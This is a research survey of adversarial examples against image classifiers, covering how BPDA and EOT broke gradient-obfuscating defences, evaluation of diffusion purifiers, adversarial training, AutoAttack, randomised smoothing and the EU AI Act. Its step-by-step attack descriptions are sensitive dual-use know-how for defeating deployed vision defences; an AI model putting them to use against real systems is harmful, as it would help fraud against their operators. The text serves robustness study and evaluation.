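In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted nine defences that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, which means their design gives an attacker no useful gradient. Adversarial examples still exist, but gradient methods such as PGD can't find them in the usual way.

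Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. Gradients *shatter* when a step in the defence has no usable slope. Four-bit rounding, for example, turns every pixel value from 94 to 110 into 102, so a slight change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Gradients become *stochastic* when the defence changes the image or network at random, because a gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. They *vanish or explode* when the defence passes an image through a long chain of calculations that makes the gradient tiny or enormous.

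To get around a shattered gradient, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a filter g changes an image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the image through the real filter and the classifier, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the *filtered* image.
3. Use it as if it were the gradient for the original image, and change the pixels accordingly.
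4. Repeat with the altered image.

With z for the filtered image, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x L\big(g(x)\big) \approx \nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Suppose the filter rounds a pixel value of 108 to 102, and the gradient there shows that brightening the pixel would raise the loss. Raising the value to 109 or 110 has no effect, but at 111 the filter's output jumps to 119. The attacker has changed the pixel by three steps and the filter's output by seventeen. The filter rounds every value from 94 to 110 to 102, and an attacker who can change a pixel by up to eight steps can move any of these values except 102 itself out of that range.

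The approximate gradient is often somewhat inaccurate, so BPDA may need more steps than ordinary PGD. If a filter changes images substantially, the attacker uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient but still uses the real filter to compute the loss.

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method behind the 3D-printed turtle, broke the random defences. Cihang Xie and colleagues had defended Inception v3 by resizing each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placing it at random inside a 331-pixel frame. This allows 12,528 combinations, and they said that attacking a large set of them was computationally impossible. EOT instead averages the gradient over a few random combinations at each step. Using it, Athalye and colleagues made the defended model give every image the label they chose, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it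 worked ten times out of ten.

PixelDefend uses a network trained to estimate how probable an image is, and rewrites each input as a similar but more probable image. Its designers considered a direct attack impractical because the gradient would have to pass through the whole rewriting process. BPDA skips that process when it computes the gradient.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, proposed image quilting, which looks like the most thorough cleaning method of all. It rebuilds the picture from a database of a million small patches cut from clean photographs, so the classifier never receives a pixel the attacker has altered. They reported that their best defences eliminated 60% of grey-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. However, the attacker's pixels still influence which patches the filter picks, and Athalye and colleagues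 exploited this by combining BPDA and EOT.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations, including quilting | ImageNet | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |

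Athalye and colleagues kept to the perturbation budget claimed for each defence. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences, which didn't hide their gradients, both used adversarial training.

Some published results had already suggested that the attacks used to test the defences were too weak. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another model. An attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can, so the white-box attack should have been at least as strong. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of hidden gradients, such as a single-step attack that outperforms an iterative one, or an attack that still fails when the attacker may change the image without limit.

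### Purifying images with diffusion models

Designers of defences responded by testing their own work against adaptive attacks. But in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests. Designers have little incentive to keep improving an attack on their own work once it fails, and the random detector of 2017 had already shown how misleading an attack's first failure can be.

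A newer kind of filter uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. To purify an image, the filter adds random noise, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. There must be enough noise to mask the adversarial change, but not so much that it erases details the classifier needs. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues reported that their version, DiffPure, outperformed adversarial training under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

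Diffusion-based purification is random and can take several hundred steps, two features that also obfuscated gradients in the 2018 defences. According to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that PGD combined with EOT is the best test of these filters. *NADD* (2026) adds that the adjoint method, which computes the gradient without storing every step, can overstate their accuracy.

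*AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another purifier, also accepts that AutoAttack makes such defences look stronger than they are, and cites several studies that attribute this to gradient obfuscation. It tests its own purifier with 200 steps of PGD and 20 random samples per step, under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Yet it uses AutoAttack, computed with full gradients, to compare the purifier with adversarial training. Both defences then face the same attack, but if that attack still overstates the robustness of purifiers, the comparison unfairly favours them.

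Testing a purifier properly takes a lot of computation. An attack with 200 steps and 20 samples per step requires computing 4,000 gradients through the whole purification process for every image. *NADD* therefore measures robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, on only 512 images. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection* uses 200 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet, so its ImageNet results may overstate the defence's robustness.

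*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much a defence's measured accuracy can depend on the choice of attack. A BPDA attack on a diffusion purifier left accuracy at 69%, and the paper concludes that the attack had failed to produce useful gradients. A later attack on a purifier reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1% on 64 images that the system had initially classified correctly. That attack ran for two days on two A100s, which are powerful AI processors.

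### What filters can still stop

Few real attackers go to such trouble. Most of the criminals in the previous section used simple tricks, and someone who downloads a ready-made attack may not consider whether the target filters its images. Purification seems to work well against such attackers. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) used AutoAttack to make adversarial examples against an ordinary ResNet-50 and found that purification neutralised them.

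Its main subject is a case in which the roles are reversed. Some people add faint perturbations to their photographs before publishing them, to stop others from editing the pictures with generative models. Here the would-be editor uses the filter, and can try one filter after another because the owner can't change a photograph that is already public. An attacker who faces a fixed filter has the same advantage over the defender.

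Protection against transferred attacks is less reliable than Guo and colleagues' 90% suggests, because they built their examples on one ordinary network and made no special effort to help them transfer. A determined attacker would use several substitute models and larger changes. The pictures that fooled Clarifai had typical changes of 23 to 31 steps, while in Dziugaite and colleagues' tests, compression alone had stopped helping at 5. A filter that smooths abrupt changes between pixels usually defeated Zhang and colleagues' adversarial clothes when they were made against one undefended detector, but seldom when they were made against three versions of it, even though none of the three used that filter.

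Hiding the filter doesn't remove the risk either. A black-box attacker can query the filter and model together and search for an image that fools the combination, without knowing there is a filter. Query monitoring may catch this, but it is a separate defence. The median filter used against image-scaling attacks remains an exception.

A better argument for these defences is that they make attacks slower. In Xu and colleagues' test, the adaptive attack took about 20 seconds per digit, some 60 times as long as the original. If the two days of computing in *Keep It Real* covered only the 64 images, each took about an hour and a half of one processor's time. Athalye and colleagues reject this argument because a defence that takes ten times as long to break is no more robust. They are right that a researcher can't claim robustness on this basis, but for a website that receives thousands of fraudulent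 pictures a day, an extra hour and a half of processor time per picture could make the fraud unprofitable. The extra time would matter much less to someone designing a shirt or a sticker, who computes the pattern once and can use it for years.

### Checking a claimed filter

A buyer should first ask who tried to break the filter and how. The tester needs full knowledge of the filter and ideally should want to break it. Carlini and Wagner advise building a single loss that falls only when the image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, then running a strong iterative attack on it. If the attack fails, the tester should allow larger changes to the image until it succeeds. An attack that fails even with unlimited changes is probably broken, and its failure is not evidence that the filter works.

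A claim that a filter stops attacks should also state the attacker's budget, meaning how much the image may be changed and how that change is measured. "Stops 90% of attacks" could refer to changes of one step per pixel or of twenty. If the filter is random, the claim should also state how many tries the attacker got, because someone who can submit the same picture ten times needs to get past the filter only once.

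Accuracy on clean images matters because a filter can cause errors for every customer, whether or not anyone attacks. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled 69.7% of clean images correctly without a filter, 68.0% after four-bit rounding, and 62.1% after a 3×3-pixel median filter. Their detector avoids most of this loss because it uses the filtered images only for comparison, but it wrongly rejects some clean images.

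Such false alarms can make a detector unusable even if it catches most attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it flags 1% of clean images. Even at that rate, a service that receives a million clean images a day would get 10,000 false alarms. If 100 attacks also arrived and the detector caught 90 of them, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Spending 30 seconds on each alarm would take about 84 staff hours a day. Feature squeezing's false alarm rate of 8.3% on ImageNet would produce about 83,000 false alarms a day.

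For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 90 of the million clean images, or 0.009%. A test on a few hundred clean images can't establish a rate that low. Even if a detector flagged none of 10,000 clean images, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 false alarms a day.

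## Adversarial training and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Only two of the nine ICLR 2018 defences did not hide their gradients, and both used adversarial training. This method changes the model rather than the image. It attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the leading public model now classifies 74% of test images correctly under a standard set of strong attacks, up from 44% for the best-known model of 2017. Nobody can prove that a better attack won't lower that figure. Randomised smoothing, another method, does come with a proof, but only for very small changes to the image.

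### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each image first, within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, a search for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a loss of 0.1 unmodified and 2.3 after the worst allowed change. Ordinary training minimizes the 0.1, while adversarial training minimizes the 2.3. If the worst-case loss were almost zero, no allowed change could fool the model, whatever method the attacker used. But nobody can compute the true worst case for a large network, so the training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to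 approximate it.

With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images and move each to a random point within 8 steps (out of 255) of the original.
2. Run seven rounds of PGD on each image, changing every pixel value by 2 steps per round and leaving the weights alone.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.
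4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust them slightly to reduce it.
5. Throw the altered images away and take the next batch.

The fourth step treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

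Adversarial training can fail if the training attack is too weak or the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images from the single-step FGSM attack with a large budget, the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label. A robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary outside a box of possible images around each photograph, which requires a more complicated boundary and therefore a larger network.

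Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. Attacks made without access to its weights were weaker, but they worked better when the substitute model was also adversarially trained. Images made on an ordinarily trained copy of the network left accuracy at 85.6% or more, while images made on another adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2%.

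Generating the attacks makes adversarial training slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with ten attack rounds takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step. An attack round doesn't need the gradients for the weights, so it takes about two-thirds as much compute as an ordinary step, and ten rounds take as much as about 6.7 ordinary steps. Their method then updates the weights using both the clean and the altered images, which adds the equivalent of about two more steps.

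In 2019, researchers proposed shortcuts meant to remove most of the extra computation that adversarial training requires. Two of them later scored 41.5% and 44.8% in an independent robustness test on CIFAR-10, close to the Mądry model's 44.0%, so training with less computation need not sacrifice much robustness.

### Trading clean accuracy for robustness

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the errors a model makes under attack into two groups. The first is images the model gets wrong even without an attack. The second is images it gets right, but which lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change moves them across it. For the Mądry network under PGD, the first group is 12.7% of images and the second is 41.5%.

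Reducing the number of correctly classified points that an attacker can flip can increase the number misclassified without an attack. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line from 0 to 1, whose labels alternate between negative and positive in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips labels every clean point correctly, but an attacker who can move a point by ε can always push it into the next strip. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, and no attacker can increase its error.

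Their method, TRADES, gives each group its own term in the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),\,y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards the right label on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the clean and altered images, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Since the second term doesn't use the true label, TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. The next table shows the effect of β on a small network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

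| β | Clean images correct | Attacked images correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

When β is small, increasing it improves robustness substantially with little loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and raises accuracy under attack by eleven. Going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.4, which is about as much as the result varies between training runs. On MNIST's handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of β, so the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

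### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

The reliability of these accuracies depends on the attacks used to measure them. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new defence, because designers often tune attacks badly when testing their own defences.

They traced many failures of PGD to two causes. One is a fixed step size, which may suit one model and not another. The other is the usual training loss. If a network is extremely confident, the probability of the correct label rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes zero, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. A designer can cause this by accident, since multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes none of the predicted labels but makes the network look far more certain. Croce and Hein therefore introduced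 a loss that ignores the scale of the logits:

$$\text{DLR}=-\,\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

Here Z_y is the logit of the correct label, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10 for the correct label and 7 and 4 for the next two labels, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5. The loss becomes positive only when the predicted label changes.

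AutoAttack, their test, runs four attacks on each image:

- PGD with the ordinary loss and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, then resumes from the best image so far.
- The same attack with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
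- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes, uses no gradients and stops after 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a model as robust on an image only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points.

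The results for single models show why testing a defence against one attack isn't enough. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.5% accuracy against the first attack but had 0% after the second. Square Attack reduced another defence's accuracy more than any of the three gradient-based methods did, which is a typical sign of obfuscated gradients. Adversarially trained models mostly stayed close to their reported accuracy. The Mądry network fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, and TRADES, on a larger network than the one in the table above, fell from 56.4% to 53.1%.

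Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it as one. *RobustBench* (2020) sets out the leaderboard's rules, which exclude defences that behave randomly or run an optimisation for every image, because such defences can hinder gradient attacks without making the model more robust. This excludes the random diffusion purifiers of the previous section. The leaderboard does accept models with mathematical guarantees, and it adds results from better attacks when someone finds them.

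One such correction changed the top of the CIFAR-10 table. MeanSparse, an addition to an already robust network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse, using the BPDA method that broke the 2018 filters, lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

### From 2017 to 2026

The next table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, which has full access to the model's weights. Each test image counts as one attempt, which succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label. The attack budget for the ImageNet models is half that for the CIFAR-10 models, so the two groups aren't comparable.

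| Model | Test and budget | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| An early public model, 2019 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% |
| A Swin-B transformer, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.1% | 53.1% |

The network from Bartoldson and colleagues still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. The Swin-B result comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which tested public models on only 1,000 ImageNet photographs, so the margin of error is about three points. The comparison also leaves out some leading models, so the best ImageNet figure is probably somewhat higher. Every model in the paper's table that scored between 39% and 54% under AutoAttack scored 2.3 to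 6 points higher under 100 rounds of PGD alone, so PGD results still need to be adjusted downward.

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness applies to a given network and set of training images. Both measures have risen over time because networks and training sets have improved. Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that secure networks seemed within reach, but nine years later an attacker who knows the leading model's weights can still make it mislabel 26% of CIFAR-10 images, which are tiny and fall into only ten categories.

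### Generated images and larger networks

Much of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 comes from adversarial training on generated images. Researchers train a generator, such as a diffusion model, to produce new images that resemble those in the dataset. The leading network used 500 million training samples, including 300 million different generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained another model only on generated images, and it reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the previous record.

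Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this could go. They trained hundreds of combinations of network, number of images and image quality, then fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains however large they get. Poorer images raise E and make additional data less useful.

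The fit suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computing budget, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.6%, about one point above the old record, which was set by a network of 267 million weights. A smaller network also costs an operator less to run.

On ImageNet, size helps but evidently isn't the only factor. In the 2026 test, XCiT models with 26, 46 and 104 million weights scored 43.1%, 47.0% and 49.6%, while a different transformer with only 23 million scored 49.5%.

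The formula also predicts that CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The leading network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates the trend almost a billionfold, which makes the exact height of the plateau a guess. It is much safer to conclude that scaling up present methods would be impractical, since even a thousandth of the estimated computation would take those chips about three years.

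The cost of adversarial training is also a problem for vision-language models. Many products use the same image encoder and inherit its weaknesses, so making that encoder robust would protect all of them. But training a large model is expensive even without generating attacks, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that researchers already doubt whether making such models robust is practical.

### When people misread the image too

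To see what a score of 90% would mean, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The three people got about 64% right on average. If they had labelled the rest of the test set correctly, their accuracy on all 10,000 images would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

Many of these images no longer matched their labels. In one, a horse had changed so much that people disagreed with the label. The researchers called 727 images invalid because fewer than two of the four participants identified them correctly and none did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the participants gave the same wrong answer.

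An ordinary network reacts to faint patterns that people can't see, so an attacker can fool it without visibly changing the object. A robust network ignores most of those patterns, so the attacker has to make the image start to look like something else. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 pixels wide, changing each color value by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale can be enough.

The agreement between the predicted plateau and the human score is weak evidence that 90% is a real limit, because the human score came from only three people, all from the team that made the prediction, and nobody had optimised the images to fool people. The invalid images are a more solid finding, because they show that part of the remaining gap is a fault in the test. Excluding them raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%, though the higher figure is slightly too high because the researchers looked for invalid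 images only among those their network got wrong.

### What adversarial training costs its users

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would be on the same clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 RobustBench models. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255.

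Compared with the best ordinary model of any design, the average loss was 12.0 and 17.9 points. These gaps are larger partly because the best ordinary models use bigger networks and, in some cases, enormous extra datasets, so they overstate the accuracy lost to robustness itself. The 8.5-point figure may understate that loss, because Bunzel compared the ImageNet models with ordinary ones trained by their original recipes, and newer recipes produce more accurate models. The leading CIFAR-10 network trails the best ordinary model by only 5.8 points, but its error rate on unattacked pictures is 6.3% instead of 0.5%, or about thirteen times as high.

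Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how often attacks occur and what they cost. The formula of Raff and colleagues assumed that a resistant model does as well under attack as on anything else, which none of these models does. Let z be the clean accuracy lost, R the share of attacked images that the robust model still gets right, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model is the better choice when

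$$r\,p\,R>(1-p)\,z$$

With Bunzel's ImageNet averages, R is 46.7% and z is 8.5%. If all errors are equally harmful, attacks would have to make up more than 15% of inputs to justify the robust model. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, one attack in about 550 inputs is enough. If attackers lack the weights, both models would resist more attacks, so an operator would need different values.

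The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within the budget used in training. The minimum and maximum in the training formula cover only allowed changes, so adversarial training does not train the network to resist any others. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks slightly exceeded that limit.

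Stickers and printed shirts far exceed such a perturbation budget. Models can be trained against these patterns, but, as in the clothing experiment, this training helps much less once the attacker designs the pattern for the trained model.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a proof of robustness instead of relying on a search for ever stronger attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, make many copies of the image, and add different random noise to each. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. The noise has standard deviation σ, measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.5, the noise is much larger than the adversarial changes it protects against, and it masks them.

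Suppose the most common label wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. No change with an ℓ2 size smaller than R can then alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p = 0.99 it gives 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

The proof rests on how much two clouds of noise overlap. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but most of the new cloud covers the same region as the old one. The worst case for the defender is that all the copies with a different label lie on the side towards which the attacker moves, behind a flat border. The original label's share then falls to

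$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

A shift of 0.5 would lower a share of 99% to 91% at worst. A shift of 1.16 could lower it to 50%, at which point another label might win. A classifier with exactly this flat border could exist, so p alone can't support a larger radius. The argument doesn't depend on the network's design, so it works for networks far too big for other methods of proof. The network does have to recognise very noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them.

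The software cannot test every possible noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a single graphics card. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 99.993%, which caps the radius at about 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

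An operator who needs only the label can use 100 copies of the image, which took 0.15 seconds. In one setting, the software then returned no label for 12% of ordinary test images because the vote was too close. An attacker could also try to cause close votes, which would disable the system without producing a wrong label.

The next table shows certified accuracy, the share of 500 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius. Each result uses the best noise strength for that radius.

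| ℓ2 radius | Correct on clean images | Correct and guaranteed | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certification of a single photograph guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's label won't change under perturbations within the certified radius. That label can still be wrong, and without the true label, an operator can't tell whether it is correct.

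### Comparing the radius with 8/255

A change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ2 size of

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2$$

This is more than ten times the radius of 1.16, so the guarantee doesn't cover even half the budget that researchers use for CIFAR-10. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount, the guarantee holds only up to about 0.8/255 per value, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

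A change of 8/255 would not necessarily fool the smoothed classifier. The guarantee is calculated for the worst possible network with a given p, and a real one may withstand much larger changes. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits also allow different sets of changes, neither of which contains the other. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 allows an attacker to turn one value from black to white, or to change 1,000 values by about 9/255 each, and both changes exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

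Image size accounts for much of the difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of only 1.7. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images also stay recognisable under stronger noise. A defender can therefore raise σ to get a larger certified radius, but this lowers accuracy, as the table shows.

A patch is again too large for the guarantee to cover. If it covers 32 by 32 pixels and changes each value by half the range, its ℓ2 size is about 28. A guarantee against patches needs a different method, such as PatchCleanser's masks.

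### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack, and companies may use adversarial training, input filtering or other controls. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

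These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as remote facial identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Several systems in the earlier sections fall outside Article 15. The Act's list excludes software that only verifies a person's claimed identity, such as a bank's face check. The Act leaves the requirements for cars to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't directly apply to a camera that reads traffic signs.
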